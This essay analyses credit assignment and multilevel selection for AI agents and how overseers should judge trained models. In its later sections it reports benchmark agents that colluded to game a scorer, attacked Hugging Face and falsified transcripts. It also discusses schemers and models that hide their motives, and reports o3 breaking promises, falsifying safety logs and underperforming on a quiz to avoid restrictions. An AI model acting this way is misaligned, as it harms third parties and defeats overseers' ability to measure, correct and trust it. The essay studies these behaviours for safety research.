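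Population-based training, which adds an outer loop to the learning process, did not work well in a simulated news service. Across 20 trials with it and 20 without, the outer loop made predictions improve faster, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, and below that level the outer loop was associated with less change. The simulation assumes that recommendations alter people's interests, so it shows that an outer loop can speed up such changes but not how large they would be in a real service.

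Of these designs, the prisoner's dilemma test best supports the distinct-levels view. The inner loop favours defection and the outer loop favours cooperation, and removing the outer loop reverses the result even though the rewards stay the same. As with the twenty agents, this is evidence that two causes oppose each other, but not that there are two long-run fitnesses.

Whether cooperation counts as a failure depends on the designer's purpose. The researchers wanted a learner that ignored the future, so a learner that cooperated failed their test. A designer who wanted the highest total reward would call the same cooperation a success.

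## Whether individual and team objectives can be put on one scale

The learners in the previous section were all judged by a final measure that their designers had chosen. Members of a team may each have a measure of their own. To weigh one agent's gain against its team's loss, a company needs the two to be commensurable, meaning that it can express both on one scale. There are three possibilities:

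- The team has one objective, and the company can calculate each agent's share of the result.
- The agents have separate objectives in a common unit, such as dollars.
- The agents have separate objectives with no common unit, such as speed and safety, so any total depends on weights that someone has to choose.

### Dividing one team score

Suppose two agents can each work on task A, worth 10 to the team, or task B, worth 4. A second agent on the same task adds nothing. Both are on A, so the team scores 10. If one moved to B, the team would score 14.

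If agents on the same task split its value equally, each gets 5 for staying on A and would get only 4 for moving to B. An agent that maximises its own reward will therefore stay, and the team will get 4 points less than if one agent had moved.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, recommend rewards that avoid this problem. The simplest, now usually called a difference reward, is the team's score minus the score it would have had without the agent:

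$$d_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

Here $G$ is the team's score, $z$ is the list of all the agents' actions, and $z_{-i}$ is the same list without agent $i$'s action. An agent that stays on A gets 10 − 10 = 0, because its partner would have done the task anyway. If it moves to B, it gets 14 − 10 = 4.

An agent's reward is aligned with the team's score if both rank the agent's possible actions in the same order, whatever the other agents do. Tumer and Wolpert call a system with this property "factored". The equal split is not aligned because it ranks staying above moving. The difference reward is always aligned because the term it subtracts doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

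Rewarding every agent with the whole team score would also be aligned, since staying would give 10 and moving 14. But in a large team, an agent can hardly tell what its own action contributed. In a team of fifty such pairs, each with its own two tasks, moving still adds 4 points. But if the agents in the other 49 pairs choose at random, their choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 29. An agent would need roughly 400 trials of each choice to estimate those 4 points with a standard error of 2. With the difference reward, the other pairs' scores cancel out, so one trial of each choice is enough if the agent's partner stays on A.

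The designer must also decide what "without the agent" means. One version of Tumer and Wolpert's reward replaces the agent's action with a fixed one, such as doing nothing or working on B. Another subtracts the team's average score over all the actions the agent could have taken.

A better-known way to divide credit is the Shapley value, which is the average of what an agent adds to the team over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time. When both agents are on A, the first to join adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 5. An agent on B adds 4 in either order. The Shapley value therefore gives the same rewards as the equal split here and discourages the same useful move.

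| Reward | Stay on A | Move to B | Rewards always add up to the team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of each task | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Shapley value | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Half the team's score | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| Difference from doing nothing | 0 | 4 | No |
| Difference from working on B | −4 | 0 | No |
| Difference from the average of A and B | −2 | 2 | No |

The three difference rewards all make moving worth 4 more than staying, so they give the agent the same incentive. But they assign it different amounts of credit for staying (0, −4 and −2). Bourrat's division between individual and group had a similar problem, since its result depended on how he defined an individual in isolation.

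Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Calculating them exactly requires a score for every possible subset of the team, which means about a million scores for twenty agents and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Difference rewards for a hundred agents require only 101 scores. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of joining orders, but this may still require running the team many times.

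Tumer and Wolpert tested their rewards on a problem with 100 faulty measuring devices, where the aim is to choose a set whose errors average as close to zero as possible. A simple learning agent for each device decided whether to include it. Agents rewarded with the team's score had difficulty learning. Agents did best when their reward was the difference between the team's score and what it would have been had they taken their average action. A search that kept any improvement it found performed better than the first method but worse than the second. With 1,000 devices, the best method's lead over the search grew to a factor of up to twenty. The team's score is a short formula, so recalculating it for a different action by one agent takes almost no computation. With language-model agents, researchers might have to run the team again to find out what would have changed.

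### What aligned rewards leave out

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* informally describes a factored reward as one whose increase always benefits the whole system. This is true only when the agent's own action causes the increase. Suppose both agents are working on A and each has an independent 90% chance of finishing it. The team's expected score is 9.9 points, and each agent's difference reward is 0.9. If one agent stops working, the team's expected score falls to 9, but the other agent's reward rises to 9. An agent that could stop its partner would gain 8.1 points while the team lost 0.9.

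Aligned rewards can also leave a team stuck below its best possible score. Suppose a third task is worth 20 but needs both agents. If one agent is on A and the other is on B, the team scores 14, and either agent would lower that score by switching to the new task alone. Tumer and Wolpert acknowledge that aligned rewards lead only to a point where no agent can improve the score by itself.

The shop example shows why it can be hard to assign blame. Suppose the caching patch alone would be worth 3 to the company and the bulk price update alone 5, but together they are worth −2 because customers are overcharged. The difference rewards are −7 for the caching agent and −5 for the pricing agent, so each would have done better to withdraw. If both withdrew, the shop would gain nothing, when the price update alone would have earned it 5. The Shapley values are −2 for the caching agent and 0 for the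 pricing agent, but the pricing agent is not necessarily blameless.

In the coding experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, agents often passed their own tests while the pair failed. Rewarding each agent for passing its own tests would have counted most of these failures as successes. A pass-or-fail team score would have recorded the failures but given both agents in a failed pair the same score of zero.

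### Separate objectives in a common unit

Suppose the two agents belong to different companies, which split the value of a shared task in dollars. If the first company's agent moves from A to B, the first company loses 1 dollar and the second gains 5. If the second company pays the first 3 dollars to make the move, both end up with 7 dollars instead of 5. The common unit lets them see that the gain is larger than the loss and agree on a payment. Without payments, the move would still raise the total, but the first company would have no reason to agree to it.

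Designers can also make agents respond to each other's rewards. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play games in which each agent gained by collecting apples but the group needed some restraint or unrewarded work. Each agent learned from its own score plus an internal reward based on all the players' scores. The researchers evolved the internal reward separately from the agents' behaviour and selected it by the group's total score. The agents learned to cooperate even in randomly formed groups. Group fitness was simply the sum of the agents' scores, because every score was in the same unit.

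### Objectives without a common unit

Suppose one agent in a support team tries to close as many requests as possible and another tries to prevent complaints. Under one arrangement, the team closes 100 requests a day with 5 complaints, and under another it closes 80 with 1 complaint. The first is better if avoiding a complaint is worth fewer than 5 closed requests, and the second is better if it is worth more. The team's records don't contain that exchange rate. Without it, the company can rank two arrangements only if one is at least as good as the other on both measures.

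Converting each measure to a scale from 0 to 1 still requires the company to choose weights. If it divides requests by 100 and complaints by 10, then subtracts the complaint score from the request score, the first arrangement scores 0.5 and the second 0.7. If it divides complaints by 100 instead, the scores are 0.95 and 0.79, and the ranking reverses. Harsanyi's theorem, which Ngo discussed in connection with groups of agents, doesn't settle the choice either, since it implies that the group must use weights but doesn't determine which ones.

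The genetic algorithm that Warrell and colleagues analysed has such a weight, $\kappa$, which is multiplied by a group's similarity score to give the group a fitness bonus. Suppose one group has two completely different members with fitnesses of 0.9 and 0.3, and another has two identical members with fitnesses of 0.5. The members' fitnesses add up to 1.2 and 1.0, and the similarity scores are 0.5 and 1, so the groups' fitnesses are $1.2 + 0.5\kappa$ and $1.0 + \kappa$. The mixed group is fitter if $\kappa$ is below 0.4, and the uniform group is fitter if it is above. Once a programmer sets $\kappa$, it helps determine which groups reproduce, but the members' own fitnesses are no basis for choosing its value.

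Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026), in *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, made a similar choice in a simulation of groups of up to 50 moving agents. An agent gains resources by "grazing", which means moving more slowly than its group's average. When two agents overlap, resources flow from the richer one to the poorer one. An agent reproduces after its resources stay above one threshold for 40 steps, and dies after they stay below a lower threshold for 40 steps, except for five founders that never die.

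Selection between groups acts on the parts of the control network that all members share and on the rule for mutating their offspring. A group's fitness is

$$f = f^{(e)} + \mu f^{(a)},$$

where $f^{(e)}$ is the resources its members gain by grazing minus what they lose through movement and other running costs, and $f^{(a)}$ adds up the ages of all living members at every step. The weight $\mu$ is $5 \times 10^{-8}$. An agent that lives for 500 steps adds about 125,000 to $f^{(a)}$, so its whole life counts for about 0.006 units of resources. That rate does not follow from the rules for birth and death, and individuals have no score on this scale, only thresholds to meet.

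Over 2,000 generations, both parts of group fitness rose and then levelled off. Exchange between agents also increased, although the fitness formula omits it because one agent's gain is another's loss. In a longer run with the evolved network, agents switched between grazing and exchange while the proportions in the group stayed roughly stable. With a random network, net intake and exchange both stayed near zero, so these results depended on the evolved network. The researchers report only one value of $\mu$, and a larger weight on age might have favoured groups with fewer, longer-lived agents.

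### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks, when a group formed among them. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, as OpenAI intends in most training and evaluation. Each had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that would prove it had succeeded.

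*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigation was done at OpenAI's invitation.

For an agent, success meant a passing score on its own task. Many had impossible tasks because the specified weakness could not be exploited. The group therefore looked for a general method that would make the automated scorer pass all of them. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer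 worked.

As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had, and much of their joint effort went into a problem that existed only in their beliefs about the scorer. Their aim also differed from reward in the sense used here, because this was an evaluation and the scores were not used to train them.

Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances to get information for the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by the agents' focus on collective efforts over individual goals. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often judged the sacrifice to be small. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it had nothing to lose because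 it was already disqualified, and that the result could save hundreds.

This argument treats passing scores as a common unit. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that an experiment has a 1% chance of letting 300 others pass. By running the experiment, it gives up 0.02 expected passes of its own and adds 3 expected passes for the group. A difference reward based on the group's passes would also favour running the experiment.

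For the evaluators, success meant accurately measuring what each agent could do alone within the limits of its task. Three hundred undeserved passes would count as a gain for the group but make that measurement less accurate. Better credit assignment within the group would only have made it more effective at defeating the evaluation, and no agent's score reflected the damage to Hugging Face.

Whether a sacrifice counts as a success also depends on whether one scores runs or models. Many of the agents were separate runs of the same model. If OpenAI had judged that model by its average score, a run that failed so that hundreds of others passed would have raised the average. This resembles selection in a group of clones, where one member can lose without the group losing any genes. But there is no sign that the agents reasoned this way. Wijk and colleagues attribute their participation to a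 belief that the research would be broadly useful and to a general inclination to help their "peers".

The group was more than a set of agents doing the same thing. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The investigators think a single agent of similar ability could not have made some of the group's progress, even if it ran for a long time. On Bourrat's criterion, this is a good reason to treat the group as a real unit, although its members sometimes clashed and failed to coordinate.

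The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about what the agents did. The investigators had six days on site and did not have all the communications. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

### Treating institutions as units of selection

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) proposes using multilevel selection to understand and design institutions for AI. The higher-level units are firms with different rules. A rule is supposed to spread if it makes people and AI agents work together well and disappear if it doesn't.

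Its main example is a prisoner's dilemma measured in years of jail. If both players cooperate, each serves 1 year. If only one defects, the defector serves none and the other serves 3. If both defect, each serves 2. An institution then adds $\lambda k$ years to a defector's sentence, where $k$ is the number of times that player has defected before. Once $\lambda k$ is above 1, cooperating gives a player the shorter sentence whatever the other player does. With $\lambda = 0.5$, that happens after three defections.

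The idea comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities sharing a resource often manage it well with penalties that start small and increase. In Maine's lobster fishery, for example, a fisher who enters another group's territory may first get a warning and later lose his gear. The penalties work only if someone can detect the offence. The agents in the Hugging Face incident researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small-scale falsifications.

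To compare whole sets of rules, the proposal gives each set $j$ a fitness of

$$V_j = \alpha\,\bar\pi_{h,j} + \beta\,\bar\pi_{ai,j} + \gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(\pi_h,\pi_{ai}) - c_j.$$

Here $\bar\pi_{h,j}$ and $\bar\pi_{ai,j}$ are the average performance of humans and of AI agents under those rules, and $c_j$ is the cost of running the rules. The covariance is meant to measure how well humans and AI agents complement each other. Rule sets with above-average fitness become more common.

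The choice of weights can determine which rules spread. Suppose one set of rules gives humans a performance of 6 and AI agents 2, while a second set gives humans 3 and AI agents 7, with zero covariances and equal costs. If both weights are 1, the totals are 8 and 10, so the second set spreads. If the weight on human performance is raised to 2, the totals are 14 and 13, so the first set spreads.

The proposal also expands the Price equation with separate terms for humans, AI agents and interactions between them. Taken literally, this version isn't an identity, because it doesn't always account for all of the change in average performance. In an organisation with a single group of one human and one AI agent, every covariance is zero because each covers only one case. Yet average performance rises if the AI agent performs better and its way of working is copied more often. The expansion can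 still suggest what to look for in a mixed organisation.

One case study in *From Firms to Computation* is an Amazon scheduling algorithm that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. The schedules complied with company policy and scored well on some efficiency measures, but absences and safety incidents increased and workers protested. The company eventually abandoned the system, and the paper presents this as selection against bad rules. One abandoned system is weak evidence that such rules are generally selected against, and this one was dropped only after it had harmed workers.

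With enough data, economists might estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by observing which firms grow. The weights would then describe selection in that market. Even if they showed that workers' rest contributes little to a firm's growth, that would not determine how much rest ought to count when a company chooses its schedules.

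## What overseers of inner optimisers should measure

An overseer of an inner optimiser is anyone who decides whether to keep, retrain or release a trained network that may have an objective of its own. The overseer mostly sees how the network behaves in training, where several different objectives could produce the same actions, so they may not be able to tell which objective the network has.

### The behavioral selection model

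In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to reason about which objectives training is likely to produce. In their behavioral selection model, a cognitive pattern (a learned pattern inside a network that influences what the network does) gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes it to be selected. Suppose a network sometimes checks its units before answering a physics question. If checking leads to correct answers, and training strengthens whatever led to them, the network will check more often.

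The model traces the effects of an action along a causal chain. The action affects the reward, and the reward affects how much training strengthens the pattern behind the action. That affects how much influence the pattern has in deployment, when the network does real work, and influence in deployment affects what happens in the world later. A pattern could aim at any link in this chain. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of motives that could all lead to the behaviour that training selects most strongly:

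- Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment, or at something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
- Schemers aim at something that influence would later bring them, such as long-term power, and seek influence as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives, such as flattering the user and making tests pass, that together produce the same behaviour in training.

Fitness here is close to its biological sense, but the unit is a pattern in one network and leaves no offspring. Nobody has a rule for dividing a network into such patterns, so the objection that one can call any piece of a network an agent applies here too. The model is easier to defend when used to compare possible explanations for what the whole network does.

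All three families can do equally well in training, so something other than the selected behaviour must determine which one appears. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences priors. For example, training may strengthen a single goal that applies everywhere more often than a drive that applies only in some tasks. That would favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer also needs to reason about why fitness serves its real goal. If that reasoning never changes its behaviour in training, the reasoning might fade and leave a fitness-seeker.

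### Episode, return and influence

Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, January 2026) describes three kinds of fitness-seeker, one of which wants reward on the current episode. He defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action, so it need not match a single conversation. If a model earns one reward for doing a task and another for checking its work afterwards, the check is a separate episode. Several conversations that contribute to one result and share its reward are a single episode.

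Another kind wants a high return on its current action. The return is the sum of the rewards from that action onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. If three successive actions receive rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, their returns are 2, 4 and 4. Basic policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, strengthens each action in proportion to its return.

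The remaining kind wants influence in deployment, by whatever means, even if it has to give up reward to get it.

In training, these motives can be impossible to tell apart. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the return on every action then equals that reward, so a model that pursues return and one that pursues reward on the episode will choose the same actions. As long as training strengthens the patterns that earn high reward and developers release the models that earn it, a model that pursues influence will choose those actions too.

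Small details of training can prevent the pattern with the highest return from gaining the most influence. Many methods limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%, and beyond that limit a higher return does not strengthen the action further. As a simplified example, suppose training treats any return above 5 as 5. A safe answer always returns 2, while a gamble returns 30 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble has a higher average return (3 against 2), but under the cap its average is only 0.5. A pattern that maximised return would therefore take the gamble and lose influence to one that chose the safe answer.

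### Whether to admit an error

In a hypothetical example, a model writes code that contains an error, then answers a question about whether the code is sound. The code scores 5 points if nobody learns of the error. Admitting the error earns 1 point for the answer but lowers the code's score by 3, while hiding it earns no points for the answer.

| What the overseer counts | Admit | Hide |
|---|---|---|
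| Return on the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Total for the code and the answer | 3 | 5 |
| Is the model kept, if developers keep those with the highest totals? | No | Yes |
| Is the model kept, if developers drop those that hide errors? | Yes | No |

The return on the answer excludes the 3 lost points because an earlier action lost them. Admitting the error therefore counts as a success for the answer but a failure for the whole sequence. A model with the goal of gaining influence in deployment has to predict which models the developers will keep.

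By Mallen's definition, the code and the answer are separate episodes because they do not share a reward. A model that wants reward on the current episode would therefore admit the error, and only one that cared about the whole sequence would hide it. But if the developers gave both actions the combined score, the two would become one episode, and the first model would also hide the error, to get 5 instead of 3. Its motive would be the same, but the unit it was trying to benefit would now include both actions.

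Developers who want honest reports have a good reason to score writing faulty code separately from admitting it, so that the model is penalised for the faulty code and credited for the admission. A combined score would train the model not to report faulty code.

### What is left after selecting against visible motives

Mallen thinks developers would probably notice a model that wanted only reward on the current episode. For example, they could run what he calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the model full control of its own training in an isolated environment. The test works only if the model believes the offer. A model that wanted only current reward would set that reward to the maximum, even if it knew the developers would discard the model afterwards. A model that wanted influence in deployment would refuse, because accepting would end its influence.

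After developers notice a misaligned motive, they still want a useful model, so they may train against whatever revealed it. Mallen says that developers racing competitors must choose between releasing a visibly misaligned model, training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind. Each round of training against the signs favours motives that do not show, and a model that cares about being kept has a reason to hide its motives. Selecting against short-horizon motives may therefore favour longer-horizon ones.

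Part of this argument follows from simple filtering. Suppose developers train 100 models, of which 50 have the intended motive, 40 seek reward and 10 seek influence. A test exposes 90% of the reward-seeking models, 10% of the influence-seeking models and none with the intended motive, and the developers discard every model it exposes. That leaves 50 models with the intended motive, 4 that seek reward and 9 that seek influence. The share with an unintended motive falls from 50% to 21%, so the test was worth running. But the share that seeks influence rises from 10% to 14%, and these models are now 9 of the 13 with an unintended motive.

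The result depends heavily on the starting mix. If only 1 of the 100 models had wanted influence and 49 had wanted reward, models that want influence would be less than 2% of those left. Retraining could be worse than filtering, because developers who train a model until it passes can change its motives or teach it not to believe the offer. The argument includes no estimate of how often that would happen.

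The same reasoning suggests that developers might deliberately encourage a short horizon. Mallen discusses MONA, a method that adds an approval score to each action so that developers can adjust how much training strengthens that action. This could favour a model that cares only about its current action, and a single action leaves little room for a large plan. He does not find this very reassuring, since the model might still cooperate with itself across separate actions. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model a desire for a high score. In deployment, developers could easily satisfy that desire by promising the model the maximum score if it behaves safely.

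### Doubts about the argument

The evidence for this sequence of events is thin. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a follow-up, calls its own analysis "inherently speculative". The experiments described below show models that respond to what they think a grader rewards, but none of the experiments follows a model while developers train that tendency out and a desire for influence replaces it.

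The argument from priors may also count against influence-seekers. If a schemer's unused reasoning fades in training, an influence-seeker's readiness to give up reward in order to be kept could also fade, because that readiness rarely matters in training either. Mallen acknowledges this in a footnote. He replies that developers also select models by their evaluation results, which could keep the readiness alive, but he admits that this would help schemers too.

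More basically, models may not have motives this clear. Mallen calls his three cases idealised and expects real models to have a mix of motives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit none of the cases well, since some gave up their own chance of passing to help other agents, though many had little to lose.

Nostalgebraist's *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from flexible pursuit of reward. For example, a model may exaggerate its success to please a user, and keep doing so even after readily agreeing that this user dislikes it. If the model were trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge, that information should change its behavior. Mallen and Shlegeris would call such a model a kludge.

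A researcher who had worked on measuring reward-seeking replied that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants. Nostalgebraist accepts this, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how far it extends to everyday use. Another commenter noted that graded training tasks tend to be long and unsupervised, while everyday sessions are short and the user often corrects the model. A model might therefore cheat less in everyday use because nobody is grading it or because the user keeps correcting it. Two things change at once, as in the shop example, and testing short graded tasks and long ungraded ones would separate them.

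### Reward-seeking in trained models

If several motives produce the same behaviour in training, an overseer needs other evidence to tell which one the system has. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes two ways to get it. Researchers can examine the network's internals to find what its behaviour depends on, or create a situation in which the motives would lead to different actions.

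Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took the second approach by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader $G$ rewards some behaviour $f$ while another authority $D$, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy does $f$, the gap is

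$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $\neg f$ is the opposite behaviour. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the other authority. The second authority is needed because a well-meaning model that learned only what the grader rewards might assume that users want it too.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training for capabilities, before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the work only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40% and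 24%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The late version broke the promise about as often before it saw the documents as after, so the 87% does not mean that they made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. This is still bad news for an overseer, because it suggests that the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader.

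The researchers also used style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader rose during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed much less. The rise was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two. In a separate test, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with rewards for cheating on coding tests raised the average gap on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the same comparison on Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

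A reader of the accompanying post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, suggests that a model may associate tasks with school, where people are graded, because it was trained on ordinary text about schools. That might explain why a model reasons about graders at all. It does not by itself explain why the gap grows, since the early and late versions had been trained on the same text before this training began. However, the evidence that the gap grows comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short tasks. The method also assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs.

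OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3 reasoned more about rewards and oversight as its capabilities training progressed. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues had found that the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Its actions did not always change with its reasoning. In a test where it could give a safety board false answers, misaligned actions fluctuated with no significant net change. The researchers also could not determine the model's reasons from its written reasoning, which used words such as "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably.

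Comparing the late version with the released o3 comes closest to testing Mallen's argument, because safety training took place between them. The table shows the share of cases with reasoning about rewards or oversight, and the share with misaligned actions.

| Test | Such reasoning, late version and released o3 | Misaligned actions, late version and released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying safety logs | 54.9% and 2.7% | 95.2% and 0.7% |
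| Deliberately doing badly on a quiz to avoid restrictions | 23.5% and 54.5% | 1.7% and 10.8% |

OpenAI could not yet tell whether safety training had worked in the log test or the model had stopped writing down this kind of reasoning. In the quiz, the model learns that a high score will lead to restrictions such as a block on its deployment, and the released o3 seems to have done badly partly to avoid them. This looks more like a concern with deployment than with reward. Mallen would predict this behaviour, but OpenAI describes such increases as rare, and one test cannot show that selection against reward-seeking caused this one.

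Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as influence. A variation might do so by teaching one copy of the model that the grader rewards single quotation marks but that developers discard models that use them, and teaching another copy the reverse. A model that pursued reward for its own sake would use the style the grader rewards, while one that pursued influence would use the style that keeps it from being discarded.

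### What the three positions recommend

An overseer who holds the one-process view would measure a pattern's influence over every round of selection, including the developers' decisions about what to release. On this measure, a pattern that earns high reward but disappears at the next retraining has no long-run fitness, just as a tumour has no reproductive value. This is a sensible way to predict which patterns will last, but the overseer cannot use it to decide which models to keep, because long-run fitness depends partly on that decision. In the error example, admitting errors has high long-run fitness if the overseer keeps the models that do it and low fitness if the overseer discards those models.

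On the distinct-levels view, an overseer should look for opposing causes and remove them one at a time. Developers could train models with separate scores for the code and the answer, or with one combined score, and then choose among them by total score or by honesty. Running all four combinations would show how much training and the later choice each affect the rate of admission. Krueger and colleagues similarly removed the outer loop from a learning system.

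On the question-relative view, the overseer would start with the decision at hand. If the model will report its own mistakes to customers, the relevant figure is how many of its mistakes it admits in that work. If the overseer wants to predict what the next round of training will strengthen, the return on each action is more relevant.

This last approach is the best place to start, because the overseer has to make a decision and the other approaches can't guide that decision until a purpose is specified. It still needs Bourrat's rule about equal periods and environments, and often experiments that separate causes.

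### A minimum specification

Anyone who claims that an inner optimiser succeeds or is aligned should state at least five things, because leaving out any of them can reverse the conclusion.

The unit being judged matters because admitting the error is a success for the answer but a failure for the whole sequence. It also matters whether the claim is about one run of a model, all its runs or a pattern inside it, because a model that pursues reward for its own actions need not pursue reward for another run of the same model.

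The time horizon matters because developers may later discard the model that earns the most reward now. The end of the task and a year of deployment are both acceptable horizons, but evidence about one is only weak evidence about the other.

The environment includes the task, what the model believes about it and whether anyone is grading the result. The late version of o3 was mostly honest or mostly dishonest on the same task, depending on what it had learned about the grader.

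A unit's success is measured relative to its comparison class. Some training methods compare several attempts at the same task and strengthen those that beat the average. An attempt that scores 5 gains influence if the others average 3 and loses it if they average 7. Mallen points out that such a method could favour an attempt that sabotages the others.

Finally, overseers should state in the claim whose objective the unit serves, because the user, developer, grader and model may all have different ones. NIST, the US standards agency, judges cheating in evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. This is the right standard for deciding whether a test measured what it was supposed to. Finding out what the model was trying to do requires other evidence, because it may have misunderstood what the user wanted.

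The result for o3 can be stated in this form:

| Item | The finding that o3 broke its promise 87% of the time |
|---|---|
| Unit | A late version of o3, before safety training, further trained on invented documents |
| Horizon | One task |
| Environment | A coding task with a promise to a supervisor, when the model has learned that the grader rewards finishing |
| Comparison class | A copy that had learned the opposite, which broke the promise 9% of the time |
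| Whose objective | The developers', who want the promise kept |

Stated this way, the finding does not cover the released o3 or a month of unsupervised work. The list is a minimum. Calling the model an inner optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense would also require evidence that it searches for ways to reach an objective. An objective with several parts, such as speed and honesty, also needs stated weights.

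### Quality checks withheld from training

Developers can test this kind of claim by keeping some of their best quality checks out of training. The reward and the developers' objective usually agree during training, and the withheld checks are useful when they don't.

Suppose developers reward a model for admitting an error only if an automated grader can find the error too, and the grader can find half of them. The developers have a complete list of the errors, which they never use in training. They give the model 100 pieces of its own code, each with one error, and it admits 45 of the 50 errors that the grader can find but only 10 of the other 50. It may have learned to admit only what the grader can find, or the other errors may be harder to spot. To find out, the developers can present the same code as someone else's work and ask the model to find the errors. If it now finds 40 of the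 50 that the grader misses, inability probably doesn't explain why it admitted so few of them before.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used this kind of check on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI. They first trained copies of it to follow rules that included never gaming an evaluation. Then they trained both the copies and the original on coding tasks where cheating could earn reward. The withheld check was a set of new coding tasks whose automated tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating or by writing special cases for the tests.

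On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The copies trained on the rules also learned to cheat, and rewarding them for following the rules during the coding training did not reduce their cheating. But they still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks where the prompt revealed an exploitable grading method. Saying only that training on the rules reduces cheating would therefore dangerously mislead someone planning to use the model for coding.

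A failed check is good evidence that a model does not reliably serve the developers' objective in that environment, but it does not identify the motive. A model might cheat because it wants reward, because training gave it a reflex, or because it wants to avoid changes that would interfere with a longer-term goal. Højmark and colleagues' method of varying what a model believes can help distinguish a reflex from a response to the grader.

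Checks also lose value when developers use them to choose between models. Suppose developers train 20 versions, each of which would cheat on 30% of tasks in the long run, and test each on 50 withheld tasks. By chance alone, the best version will cheat on only about 18%. If the developers release that version and report its score, cheating will seem to have fallen by two fifths when it has not changed. They can correct for this by testing the chosen version on new tasks. But new tasks do not help if training has made the model better at recognising tests in general, so Mallen recommends that developers also find out why a change in training improved the results.
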